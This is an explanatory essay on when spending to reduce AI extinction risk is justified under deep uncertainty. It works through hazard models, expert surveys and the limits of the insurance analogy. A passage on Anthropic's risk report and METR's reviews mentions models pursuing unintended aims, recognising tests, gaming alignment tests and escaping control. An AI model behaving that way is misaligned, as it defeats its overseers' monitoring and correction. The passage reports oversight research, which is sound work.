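# When precautionary spending against AI catastrophe is justified if its probability is deeply uncertain

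## The decision, and the kinds of uncertainty in it

Precautionary spending against an AI catastrophe means giving up resources now to make a disaster caused by artificial intelligence less likely or less severe. Catastrophe here means human extinction or a loss about as irreversible. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in an interview with Gilson (2026), described two ways it might happen: someone uses AI to build a weapon that kills everyone, such as an engineered virus, or a superintelligent system itself wipes out humanity, perhaps without malice. Specialists disagree about the odds of a catastrophe by a factor of a hundred or more, and they also disagree about whether spending would improve those odds. People who favor the spending often call it insurance, a modest premium paid against ruin, but insurers usually have a fair idea of the odds.

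The choice itself is easy to write down. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, treats a society as one person with an income *y*, who spends an amount *x* on reducing the danger and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. The chance of extinction, δ(*x*), falls as *x* rises. If extinction does not happen, the person goes on to enjoy a remaining life worth *V*. The person picks *x* to make

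u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) β*V*

as large as possible, where u is the satisfaction that consumption brings and β shrinks future benefits a little because they come later. Another dollar is worth spending as long as the drop in danger it buys, multiplied by the value of the lives at stake, exceeds the satisfaction the dollar would have bought in the shops.

To use the formula, a government needs to know how high δ is and how much it falls as spending rises. Nobody has measured either. Most public argument is about how high δ is, but the effect of spending matters just as much, because there is no reason to spend money on a danger that money cannot reduce, however large it is.

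Economists differ on how long the sacrifice should last. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider giving up a share of consumption every year forever. Jones models a society that pays for a limited period, ten years in his baseline, before a single moment of danger. Actual spending is far from either, since Growiec and Prettner put spending on AI safety research at close to zero percent of world GDP and tiny even compared with the AI industry's research spending.

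### What counts as spending

The most obvious use of precautionary spending is safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Spending can also go to monitoring, which includes testing new systems for dangerous abilities and watching for early signs of trouble, and to preparedness, such as the capacity to contain an engineered disease. Preparedness may do little to prevent an attack, but it can keep one from becoming a catastrophe.

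The last item is harder to see because it never appears in a budget. If a government slows AI down to make it safer, people go without the medicines and higher incomes that AI would have brought them in the meantime. Those lost benefits are a cost of precaution, just as a research grant is. Jones likewise counts lost economic activity as spending when he says that the United States "spent" about 4 percent of GDP on Covid-19, a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent.

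Delaying AI can cost far more than a researcher's salary. Suppose AI would raise economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent, a figure from a scenario in Jones's earlier work. Postponing that change by one year would leave consumption about 7 percent lower in every later year than without the delay.

*Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001), a history of environmental and health hazards for the European Environment Agency, observed that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, immediate and clearly assigned to someone, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer and arrive later. This difference helps to explain why governments put prevention off. The observation applies better to research budgets than to delay, because nobody can identify the patient whom a postponed drug would have saved. The study also concluded that too much precaution can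 do harm by preventing innovations and lines of research.

### Risk, ambiguity, deep uncertainty and unawareness

People use "uncertainty" for several different conditions, and a method that suits one of them can fail in another.

**Risk** is a situation in which the probabilities of the outcomes are known or agreed. If an urn holds exactly 50 red balls and 50 black ones, nobody knows which color will be drawn next, but everybody can agree on the odds. This usage goes back to the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which reserved the word for cases where calculation or past statistics show how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group. An AI catastrophe is uncertain in this sense because it has never happened, so there are no past cases to draw statistics from,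 and one that caused extinction would leave nobody to collect them.

**Ambiguity**, also called Knightian uncertainty, is a situation in which several probabilities are defensible and the evidence does not settle which is right. An example is drawing from an urn that holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) compares this urn with one whose ratio is known. It distinguishes ambiguity from total ignorance, since evidence may rule out many probabilities and still leave several "reasonable" ones with no firm basis for choosing among them. Ambiguity can remain even when there is a lot of information, if that information conflicts. Ellsberg listed widely differing expectations among individuals as one sign by which an outsider can recognize ambiguity, and by that test the probability of an AI catastrophe is clearly ambiguous.

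An old objection to separating ambiguity from risk comes from the view Ellsberg was criticizing, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage. On that view, anyone whose choices are consistent behaves as if they had a probability for everything, and an observer could infer those probabilities from their bets. Ambiguity would then reduce to risk. Knight himself conceded that the distinction makes no difference to conduct in a single case taken in isolation, because people form an estimate and act on it. Since humanity would face this catastrophe only once, his concession seems to apply fully here.

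This argument probably settles less than it appears to. One person can choose a probability and act on it, but a government has to justify its spending to citizens and experts who have chosen different ones, and its choice gives them no reason to change theirs. Ellsberg also found that many thoughtful people continue to treat the two urns differently after someone has explained the objection to them. Whether they are right to is still disputed.

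**Deep uncertainty** is ambiguity that extends to how the system works, with no agreement on the models or their inputs. In climate economics, for example, researchers estimate the harm from warming with models that combine population and economic growth, the climate's response, the cost of cutting emissions, and the damage from heat. Some published models assume that a hot year lowers output only in that year, while others assume that warming slows growth, so the losses accumulate. No choice of parameters turns one account into the other, and economists haven't settled which is right. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 different model structures. It averages over the uncertain parameters within each structure, because they have probabilities, but keeps the results from different structures separate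 because there are no agreed probabilities for the structures.

The meaning of "deep uncertainty" varies between fields. Rennels and colleagues note that some writers use "deep uncertainty," "Knightian uncertainty" and "ambiguity" as synonyms. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the research organization RAND, uses "deep uncertainty" more broadly, to include disagreement about how to value the outcomes.

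**Unawareness** means not having thought of some of the possible outcomes, and so being unable to assign them probabilities. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were inert under ordinary conditions and less hazardous in the usual ways than the chemicals they replaced. According to the European Environment Agency, even the possibility of an ozone hole went unappreciated until 1974, when scientists proposed a mechanism by which CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. A regulator assessing CFCs in 1960 would have had no reason to ask how probable an ozone hole was.

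*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts of advanced AI are similarly placed, because they cannot even list the relevant events. It sorts possible disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet, and proposes that teams write detailed scenarios for insurance underwriters to price. Writing scenarios moves events out of the unimagined group but can't show how many remain. *Beyond Uncertainty*, by the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, is more hopeful. It argues that people cannot predict which new possibility will occur to them next, but can often tell when they are in a situation where one will, and can plan for that.

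### Four hazard models and three options

A small invented case makes the decision concrete. A government must choose what to do for the next ten years, at the end of which an AI catastrophe either happens or does not. It has three options:

- **Nothing.** It spends nothing.
- **Moderate.** It gives up 1 percent of consumption a year.
- **Large.** It gives up 5 percent of consumption a year.

The government's advisers are split between four hazard models. A hazard model specifies the probability of catastrophe and how spending changes it. If the government does nothing, the probability is 0.1 percent under *Low*, 1 percent under *Middle* and 10 percent under *High*. In these three models, moderate spending reduces the probability by a fifth and large spending halves it.

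The fourth model, *Backfire*, also starts at 10 percent, but moderate spending raises the probability to 10.4 percent and large spending raises it to 11 percent. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that humanity may be passing through a dangerous period, and that faster growth could shorten it. If they are right, precaution that slows growth could keep people in danger for longer. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a similar risk in pest control. In the 1920s, Australia released a moth to eat an invasive cactus. The moth worked, but other pest controls imported into the country ended badly. A planner who considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus overlooks the chance that the moth becomes a pest.

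One number, the cost of a catastrophe to the people now alive, comes from the real world. Jones puts it at 120 years of present consumption. He starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life when they assess safety rules, and applies it to a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Ten years later, 30 of those years remain, worth $7.5 million. After a small discount for the wait, that is roughly 120 times what an average American consumes in a year. Thirty years of life can be worth 120 years of consumption because people value being alive for more than the goods they buy.

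The figure leaves out everyone not yet born. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if those people aren't counted. Counting just one future generation as large as the present one would triple the stakes in Jones's calculation.

The expected loss in each case is the consumption given up over ten years plus the probability of catastrophe multiplied by 120. Under Middle, moderate spending of 1 percent a year for ten years comes to 0.10 years of consumption. It cuts the probability by a fifth, from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, and 0.8 percent of 120 is 0.96, so the total is 1.06. Under Backfire, large spending of 5 percent a year comes to 0.50. The probability rises to 11 percent, and 11 percent of 120 is 13.20, so the total is 13.70.

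Expected losses, in years of present consumption:

| | Low | Middle | High | Backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 | 1.20 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| Moderate | 0.20 | 1.06 | 9.70 | 12.58 |
| Large | 0.56 | 1.10 | 6.50 | 13.70 |

The arithmetic is deliberately crude. It treats giving up 5 percent of consumption as five times as bad as giving up 1 percent, and it ignores the timing of payments within the decade. It also favors spending by assuming that 5 percent a year for ten years would remove half the danger. In Jones's baseline, the same spending would remove only about 15 percent. If spending were less effective than assumed, doing nothing would look better under each of Low, Middle and High.

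Doing nothing gives the smallest loss in the Low and Backfire columns, moderate spending in the Middle column, and large spending in the High column. Under Middle, the best and worst options differ by only 0.14 years of consumption, or about seven weeks. Under High, they differ by five and a half years.

If spending works as assumed, moderate spending costs 0.10 and removes a fifth of the danger, so it is better than doing nothing when the starting probability of catastrophe is above about 0.42 percent. Going from moderate to large spending costs another 0.40 and removes a further 30 percent of the original danger, which is worthwhile above about 1.1 percent. Experts' estimates of the probability fall on both sides of these thresholds, so their disagreement affects which level of spending is best.

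Within a column the government faces ordinary risk, because the hazard model supplies the odds. The ambiguity is about which column is right. Low, Middle and High differ only in the probability of catastrophe, but Backfire differs from them in what spending does, which makes the uncertainty deep. High and Backfire both start from a probability of 10 percent, so a government that learned this was the true figure would still not know whether to spend. The table also has no column for a danger that none of the advisers has thought of.

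## How far estimates of the probability can be trusted

In the invented case, moderate spending becomes worthwhile at a probability of 0.42 percent, and large spending at 1.1 percent. Published estimates range from almost zero to more than 10 percent. All of them are judgments, so how far they can be trusted depends on who made them, what question those people were answering and what evidence they had.

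### What forecasters and researchers expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys specialists, forecasters and members of the public about AI in repeated rounds. The experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The wave also included 58 "superforecasters," who have training and a strong record in predicting world events.

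The ninth round ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. It asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. That means some 800 million deaths, which is terrible but far short of extinction. Panelists answered once for a world of slow progress, where AI is a capable assistant, and once for a world where by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

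| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the gap between the rows as roughly fivefold, which fits the two later dates, but the gap for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists agreed that the gap exists because fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first.

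A median does not show how much experts disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across the panel's questions, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if a government knew which expert to believe, it would therefore still be quite unsure.

The most thorough exercise on extinction itself is the older Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes its participants as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They went through four stages of forecasting and debate. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report the participants' estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median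 AI expert gave 3 percent, and the middle half of that group ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent, and the middle half ranged from close to zero to 1 percent. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of debate and money offered for persuading others.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction or something similar was 5 percent on most versions of the question and 10 percent on one.

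Individuals sometimes give higher estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the probability of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. *AI could make humans extinct say researchers* (Sellers, 2026) quotes an insurance executive who suspected that the estimate was linked to the company's coming share sale. Whatever the motive, Hubinger's figure is one person's opinion. Other surveys ask what should be done instead of how likely catastrophe is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that, in one such survey, more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

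### How the question changes the answer

These figures are hard to compare, and harder to use in a spending calculation, because the questions differ. In the invented case, the loss equals 120 years of consumption because everyone dies. If only a tenth of the population died, the direct loss would be about 12 years of consumption, and moderate spending would be justified only if the probability of catastrophe exceeded 4.2 percent, rather than 0.42 percent. A government that treated LEAP's answers as probabilities of extinction could overstate the case for spending by as much as a factor of ten.

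The time span of an estimate also matters. The AI experts' 3 percent estimate in the 2022 tournament covered 78 years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.4 percent per decade, just below the point at which moderate spending pays. Few of those experts would spread the risk evenly, but the headline number doesn't show how they would divide it.

AI Impacts used four wordings of the question in 2023, and its *FAQ* argues that the similar answers make the finding robust. Answers of 5 and 10 percent are close by the standards of this subject. But the 10 percent came from a wording that asked about humans failing to control advanced AI. That is only one route to the outcome in the broader question, so it should have drawn a lower number than the broader question did.

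Sometimes the people running a survey misread their own question. In an earlier round, LEAP asked panelists what share of the panel would pick "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, objected that LEAP had not asked for a probability, and the institute corrected its wording. So the 23 percent cannot be used to weight the slow and rapid forecasts when combining them.

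Estimates of the probability also depend on what precautions forecasters assume. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that an asteroid's path does not depend on us, so we can estimate the danger first and the effect of deflecting it afterwards. AI companies, by contrast, already try to make their systems controllable because customers want that. A forecaster who says 5 percent may have counted a good deal of safety work, including work that a government has yet to fund. To judge whether extra spending is justified, we need the probability with and without it, but surveys rarely collect both.

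Survey estimates also depend on who answers. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari lists several biases that could affect the 2023 survey, including a tendency to pull extreme probabilities toward the middle, which inflates small ones. Lashkari also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American scientific society for AI, who complained that many of the questions came from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk.

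### The argument for ignoring the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think these problems are bad enough that governments should not base policy on such probabilities at all. They do not object to forecasting as an academic activity.

"AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" argues that a state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so a policymaker who acts on a probability must be able to explain where it came from. An explanation is needed more when a policy's costs are high and uneven, as when a government stops companies from releasing AI models openly. This argument seems right for bans, but it has less force against a research grant, which costs taxpayers a little and doesn't restrict anyone.

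One way a forecaster might justify an estimate is by pointing to past cases. Car insurers do this, and their estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers they use for comparison, which is good enough for pricing. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths so far for a reliable trend, and that any trend would describe today's technology instead of the future systems people fear.

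A good theory could support an estimate of a catastrophe's probability even without past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilization, but astronomers can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have seen, and data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. There is no such theory for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match humans by guessing how many computations a brain performs, but even a correct guess would not show whether people could control it.

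That leaves judgment, which a forecaster might defend by citing a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. Only about one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1 percent, and even for those events the habit lowers that forecaster's score very little. An observer who wanted to be 95 percent sure of seeing the better forecaster score higher would need around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and a trillion under the Brier score, two standard ways of grading forecasts.

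These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters in the example predict different events, so luck obscures the difference in their skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough under the logarithmic rule, or about a thousand if every question concerned an event with true odds below 1 percent. People could ask that many questions. The more serious problem is that skill at forecasting rare events in general may not carry over to AI extinction, and the lack of comparable cases is again a reason to trust the forecaster less.

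In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones, such as how well AI will perform on a given test, and would restrict forecasting in policy to such questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates tend to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule may also raise estimates, since it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Pooling many forecasts does not remove a bias that the forecasters share. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons the forecasts might be too low, because they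 think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That may be fair in an argument about a ban, but a government that wants the best available estimate needs to examine why forecasts might be too low as well as too high.

### What a government can still do with them

Even if the premises about evidence are mostly sound, it doesn't follow that a government can do without a view of the odds, because it must still decide whether to spend anything. In the invented case, spending nothing is best only if the probability is below 0.42 percent or if spending fails to reduce it, so a government that spends nothing acts as though one of these were true. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a judgment about the odds when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. A reader replied under the essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways", because if nobody can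 estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that restrictions raise it.

A range can also be informative when no single number is reliable. Three quarters of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 0.25 percent or more, and three quarters gave 12 percent or less, so few of them thought the danger negligible or catastrophe likely. In LEAP's paired answers, experts expect much more danger if progress is fast, so a government can watch the pace of progress as a warning sign. The true probability could still lie outside these estimates, because a whole group can be wrong in the same direction.

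Some decisions hardly depend on the probability. If the government could remove a tenth of the danger by spending a tenth of 1 percent of consumption a year for ten years, that would be worthwhile at any probability above about 0.08 percent, so it beats doing nothing under Low, Middle and High. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar position, recommending policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. The main dispute is over expensive or restrictive measures, where the decision does depend on the probability and estimates of it are least reliable.

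### When insiders call the risk low

People with access to the systems may not estimate the danger much more reliably than outside forecasters. In its August 2026 *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assessed the danger from misalignment in its own models, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The assessment relied on several claims, including that the models probably lacked strong hidden abilities and that the company was very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. Anthropic acknowledged that it could be wrong, because models might recognize tests more often than it believed or their behavior might change suddenly as they grew. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company had raised its rating of this danger from "very low" to "low."

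In October, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They still called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

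Jurkovic and colleagues had only limited inside access. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. Anthropic shared far more private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. That review covered a different danger, from AI speeding up AI research. METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

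A risk rating of "low" has no number attached and covers only the models of one summer, so it cannot confirm or refute a forecast for 2100. But the October review does distinguish a best guess from how much confidence it deserves. If the risk is low because the models are weak, the estimate will go out of date as they improve. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even over months, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests.

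### Sets of probabilities, and what averaging loses

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Someone with an *imprecise credence* holds a set of probabilities instead of a single one. A government might put the chance of catastrophe between 0.5 and 10 percent without picking a point in that range, then compare its options at every value. If spending works as assumed in the first three hazard models, moderate spending beats doing nothing across the whole range, so the government can choose between those two without a more precise estimate.

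If the set runs from 0.1 to 10 percent, doing nothing wins at the bottom and loses at the top. The set alone then gives no answer, and the government needs another rule. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, suggests one for Jones's model. Let *a* be the action, Π the set of probabilities, and u<sub>C</sub> and u<sub>N</sub> welfare with and without a catastrophe. The government chooses *a* to achieve

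max<sub>*a*</sub> min<sub>π∈Π</sub> [ π(*a*) u<sub>C</sub>(*a*) + (1 − π(*a*)) u<sub>N</sub>(*a*) ].

For each action, the inner part finds the probability in the set that gives the worst result. The outer part then picks the action whose worst result is best.

If the evidence is too weak to support a single probability, it may also be too weak to support the ends of a range. In this example, whether the set gives an answer depends on whether its lower end is 0.1 or 0.5 percent. Including zero causes a worse problem, because the usual way of updating a probability is to multiply it by a factor that reflects the new evidence. Zero would stay zero, so no warning sign could ever remove it from the set.

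Averaging the experts' estimates avoids these problems by giving a single number, but that number depends on the kind of average. The simple mean of 0.1, 1 and 10 percent is 3.7 percent, which favors large spending. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three figures and takes the cube root, is 1 percent, the risk Jones uses in a simple version of his calculation. At 1 percent, moderate spending is best. The simple mean is correct if the government thinks each of the experts' three models is equally likely to be the true one. The geometric mean makes more sense if the experts are all estimating the same quantity and tend to be too high by a factor of ten as often as too low by the same factor. *Dissolving AI Risk*, an online essay, prompted an argument about which average to use. Its writer preferred a geometric mean of the odds but granted that there was a reasonable case for the simple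 mean.

Any average also leaves out the reasons behind the estimates, so it cannot distinguish High from Backfire, which have the same probability but call for opposite choices.

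## Where the comparison with insurance holds and where it fails

Homeowners who buy fire insurance pay more than they can expect to get back. Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a given year. The average loss is $300 a year, but the owner may gladly pay $400 because losing the house would be ruinous. People who call precautionary spending on AI "insurance" reason that a catastrophe would be far worse than a fire, so society should also be willing to pay somewhat more than the average loss it avoids.

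If the insurance argument is right, moderate spending in the invented case could be justified even if the probability of catastrophe is below the 0.42 percent threshold, just as the owner is justified in paying the extra $100.

The comparison often appears in a looser form. *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, a post on an investor's blog, presents Jones's calculation as an analogy from the insurance industry: if a life is worth $10 million, cutting one person's risk of death by 1 percentage point is worth $100,000. But the spending in that calculation helps prevent a death, whereas insurance compensates people after a loss. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) proposes its title as a slogan for a related principle, that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. This principle is a reason to look into a danger, but a government can't use it to work out how much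 to spend.

Fire insurance works because the insurer knows roughly how often houses burn, covers many houses that rarely burn at the same time, is still in business after a fire, and pays out money that lets the owner rebuild. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer list of conditions, adapted from 1980s work on insurability. Among them, the largest possible loss must be limited, and the loss must not be deliberate. The deliberate release of an engineered virus could fail both conditions.

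The most obvious difference between AI catastrophe and house fires is that its odds are unknown, but this is probably not the difference that most weakens the comparison with insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites research suggesting that insurers charge more for risks that are more uncertain. They have good reason to, because the insurer that wins a customer with the lowest price may be the one that underestimated the danger most. Some uncertainty about the odds therefore makes insurance more expensive, but still possible.

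The same work casts doubt on the claim about homeowners. Behavioral economists have found that people tend to buy too little insurance against rare, severe losses, partly because they treat very small probabilities as zero. The argument therefore has to be about what sensible people would pay for insurance, which may be more than people actually pay.

### Why pooling works, and when it stops

An insurer can accept a risk that would ruin a homeowner because it accepts thousands of them, and the lucky customers' premiums pay for the unlucky ones' houses. Suppose it covers *n* houses. The variance of each loss, a measure of how widely it can differ from the average, is σ². The correlation between any two losses is ρ, which is 0 if one fire has no bearing on another and 1 if all the houses burn together. The average loss per house then has a variance of

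σ²(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ).

The 1/*n* term comes from each house's own luck, which matters less as the pool grows. The other term comes from luck that the houses share. As *n* grows, the variance tends to ρσ². If ρ is 0, the variance is σ²/*n*, which shrinks toward zero. If ρ is 0.5, it shrinks only toward half of σ².

The square root of the variance, called the standard deviation, gives the typical gap between the actual and the expected loss in dollars. For the $300,000 house it comes to:

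| Houses in the pool | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,500 | $9,500 |
| 100 | $950 | $6,700 |
| 10,000 | $95 | $6,700 |
| 1,000,000 | $9 | $6,700 |

An insurer that charges $400 per house against an expected loss of $300 has a margin of $100 per house. If it insures a million independent houses, that margin is more than ten times the typical gap between the average loss per house and the expected loss, so the insurer is very safe. If the losses have a correlation of 0.5, the gap is more than twenty times the expected loss, and signing up more customers barely reduces it. A correlation that high would be extraordinary for house fires, but even a correlation of 0.01 would keep the gap above $900.

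Ordinary AI losses already raise this problem. Many companies build their products on the same few large models, so one fault in a model could lead all of them to file claims at once. Leung and colleagues regard this as the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI. They cite an executive at the insurance broker Aon who thought insurers could cover a very large loss at a single company, but could not easily price a mistake by an AI provider that affected many companies.

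In an extinction, everyone loses together, so ρ is 1 and the variance is σ² whether the pool has one person or eight billion. People who face a shared danger usually seek help from outside their pool, as when foreign investors cover part of a country's earthquake losses. Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, note that even in theory, insurance at a fair price depends on a large group of insurers whose combined wealth stays the same whether or not the losses happen. No such group could exist for human extinction.

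Prevention is worth at least as much when people can't pool a risk, and it can be worth more. Cook and Graham discuss an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which a community has one fire a year that does $10,000 of damage. Its uninsured residents are willing to pay $12,000 a year for a fire engine that prevents the damage. If they could insure each other, the engine would be worth only $10,000 to them, so the other $2,000 is what they would pay to be rid of a risk they can't share.

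### Money that nobody could spend

Even if an insurer could cover an AI catastrophe, there would still have to be someone for it to pay. The columnist Levine (2025) observes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that nobody would pay for human extinction, because no one would be alive to sue.

Cook and Graham's model shows why this matters for the amount of insurance worth buying. There are two possible states of the world. With probability *p* a person suffers a loss and has wealth *W*<sub>L</sub>, and otherwise has wealth *W*<sub>N</sub>. The satisfaction that wealth brings is u<sub>L</sub> in the first state and u<sub>N</sub> in the second. Insurance moves wealth between the states, and at a fair price it leaves average wealth, *p**W*<sub>L</sub> + (1 − *p*)*W*<sub>N</sub>, unchanged. The person chooses the amount of cover that maximizes

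*p* u<sub>L</sub>(*W*<sub>L</sub>) + (1 − *p*) u<sub>N</sub>(*W*<sub>N</sub>).

The best choice satisfies

u<sub>L</sub>′(*W*<sub>L</sub>) = u<sub>N</sub>′(*W*<sub>N</sub>),

where the prime marks the satisfaction from one more dollar. To see why, take a 1 percent risk. At a fair price, giving up $1 if all goes well buys $99 if it does not. The person gives up the dollar 99 percent of the time and receives the $99 only 1 percent of the time, so the trade is worth making as long as a dollar does more good after the loss than without it. A homeowner whose house has burned down is poorer, and needs each dollar more. The owner therefore keeps adding cover until a fire would make no difference to their wealth.

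Some losses don't make money more useful. Cook and Graham studied things that money cannot replace, such as family snapshots, good health or the life of a child. In one version of their model, a household insures each member for that person's net financial contribution plus funeral expenses. A dependent child's contribution is negative, and so is the household's demand for insurance on the child, even though the parents might give up nearly everything they own to save the child.

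Extinction is the extreme case. Nobody would be left to spend a payout, so u<sub>L</sub>′ is zero at every level of wealth. Cover would therefore cost money and bring no benefit, and the best amount to buy is zero, however likely or terrible the loss.

The value of prevention depends on something else, namely how much better it is to survive than not. Cutting the probability by a small amount Δ*p* is worth approximately

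Δ*p* × (u<sub>N</sub> − u<sub>L</sub>) / u<sub>N</sub>′.

Jones puts the fraction at 120 years of consumption for people now alive. Under Middle, moderate spending cuts the probability by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth 0.24 years of consumption, or nearly three months, and costs about five weeks of consumption. So these people should pay for the prevention even though they should not buy any insurance against extinction.

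Paying people beforehand is one way around the missing payout. *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, an online essay, led to a discussion of whether AI companies should compensate everyone whose life they put at risk. Its writer explained that if a disaster would kill everyone, the "premiums" would have to go to individuals in advance. One reader valued the world at twenty times its yearly output, took the superforecasters' 0.38 percent as the risk, and calculated premiums of about $100 billion a year until 2100. Another reader replied that a scheme that pays out in advance is not insurance.

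That reader seems right about the word, since such a payment is a charge for imposing danger. The charge might still give companies a reason to be careful. But some people would not accept a large risk of death for any sum, so one person could block a scheme that needed everyone's consent. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention avoids this difficulty because it needs to know what people would pay to reduce the danger, and nobody can pay more than they have.

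If a catastrophe left survivors, a payout could help some of them. But money is only a claim on goods, and paying everyone at once would not create more goods. After a worldwide collapse of farming, for example, people would need stored grain.

### Preventing a loss and making it smaller

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished three ways to deal with a possible loss. **Market insurance** is a contract that moves money from outcomes without a loss to outcomes with one. **Self-insurance**, such as storing grain, is spending that makes a loss smaller if it happens. **Self-protection** is spending that makes a loss less likely. The names are confusing, because self-insurance involves no insurer and a whole country can practise self-protection. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the categories to countries trying to make themselves secure.

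| | Against fire | Against harm from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Market insurance | A fire policy | A policy that covers a company when its chatbot gives customers false information |
| Self-insurance | Sprinklers | Food reserves, spare hospital capacity |
| Self-protection | A lightning rod | Safety research, testing before release, slower development |

Some measures fit in two rows, depending on the loss in question. The capacity to contain an engineered virus is self-insurance against an outbreak, because fewer people die, and self-protection against extinction, because the outbreak is less likely to kill everyone. The invented case has only two outcomes, catastrophe or none, so any measure that helps counts as self-protection.

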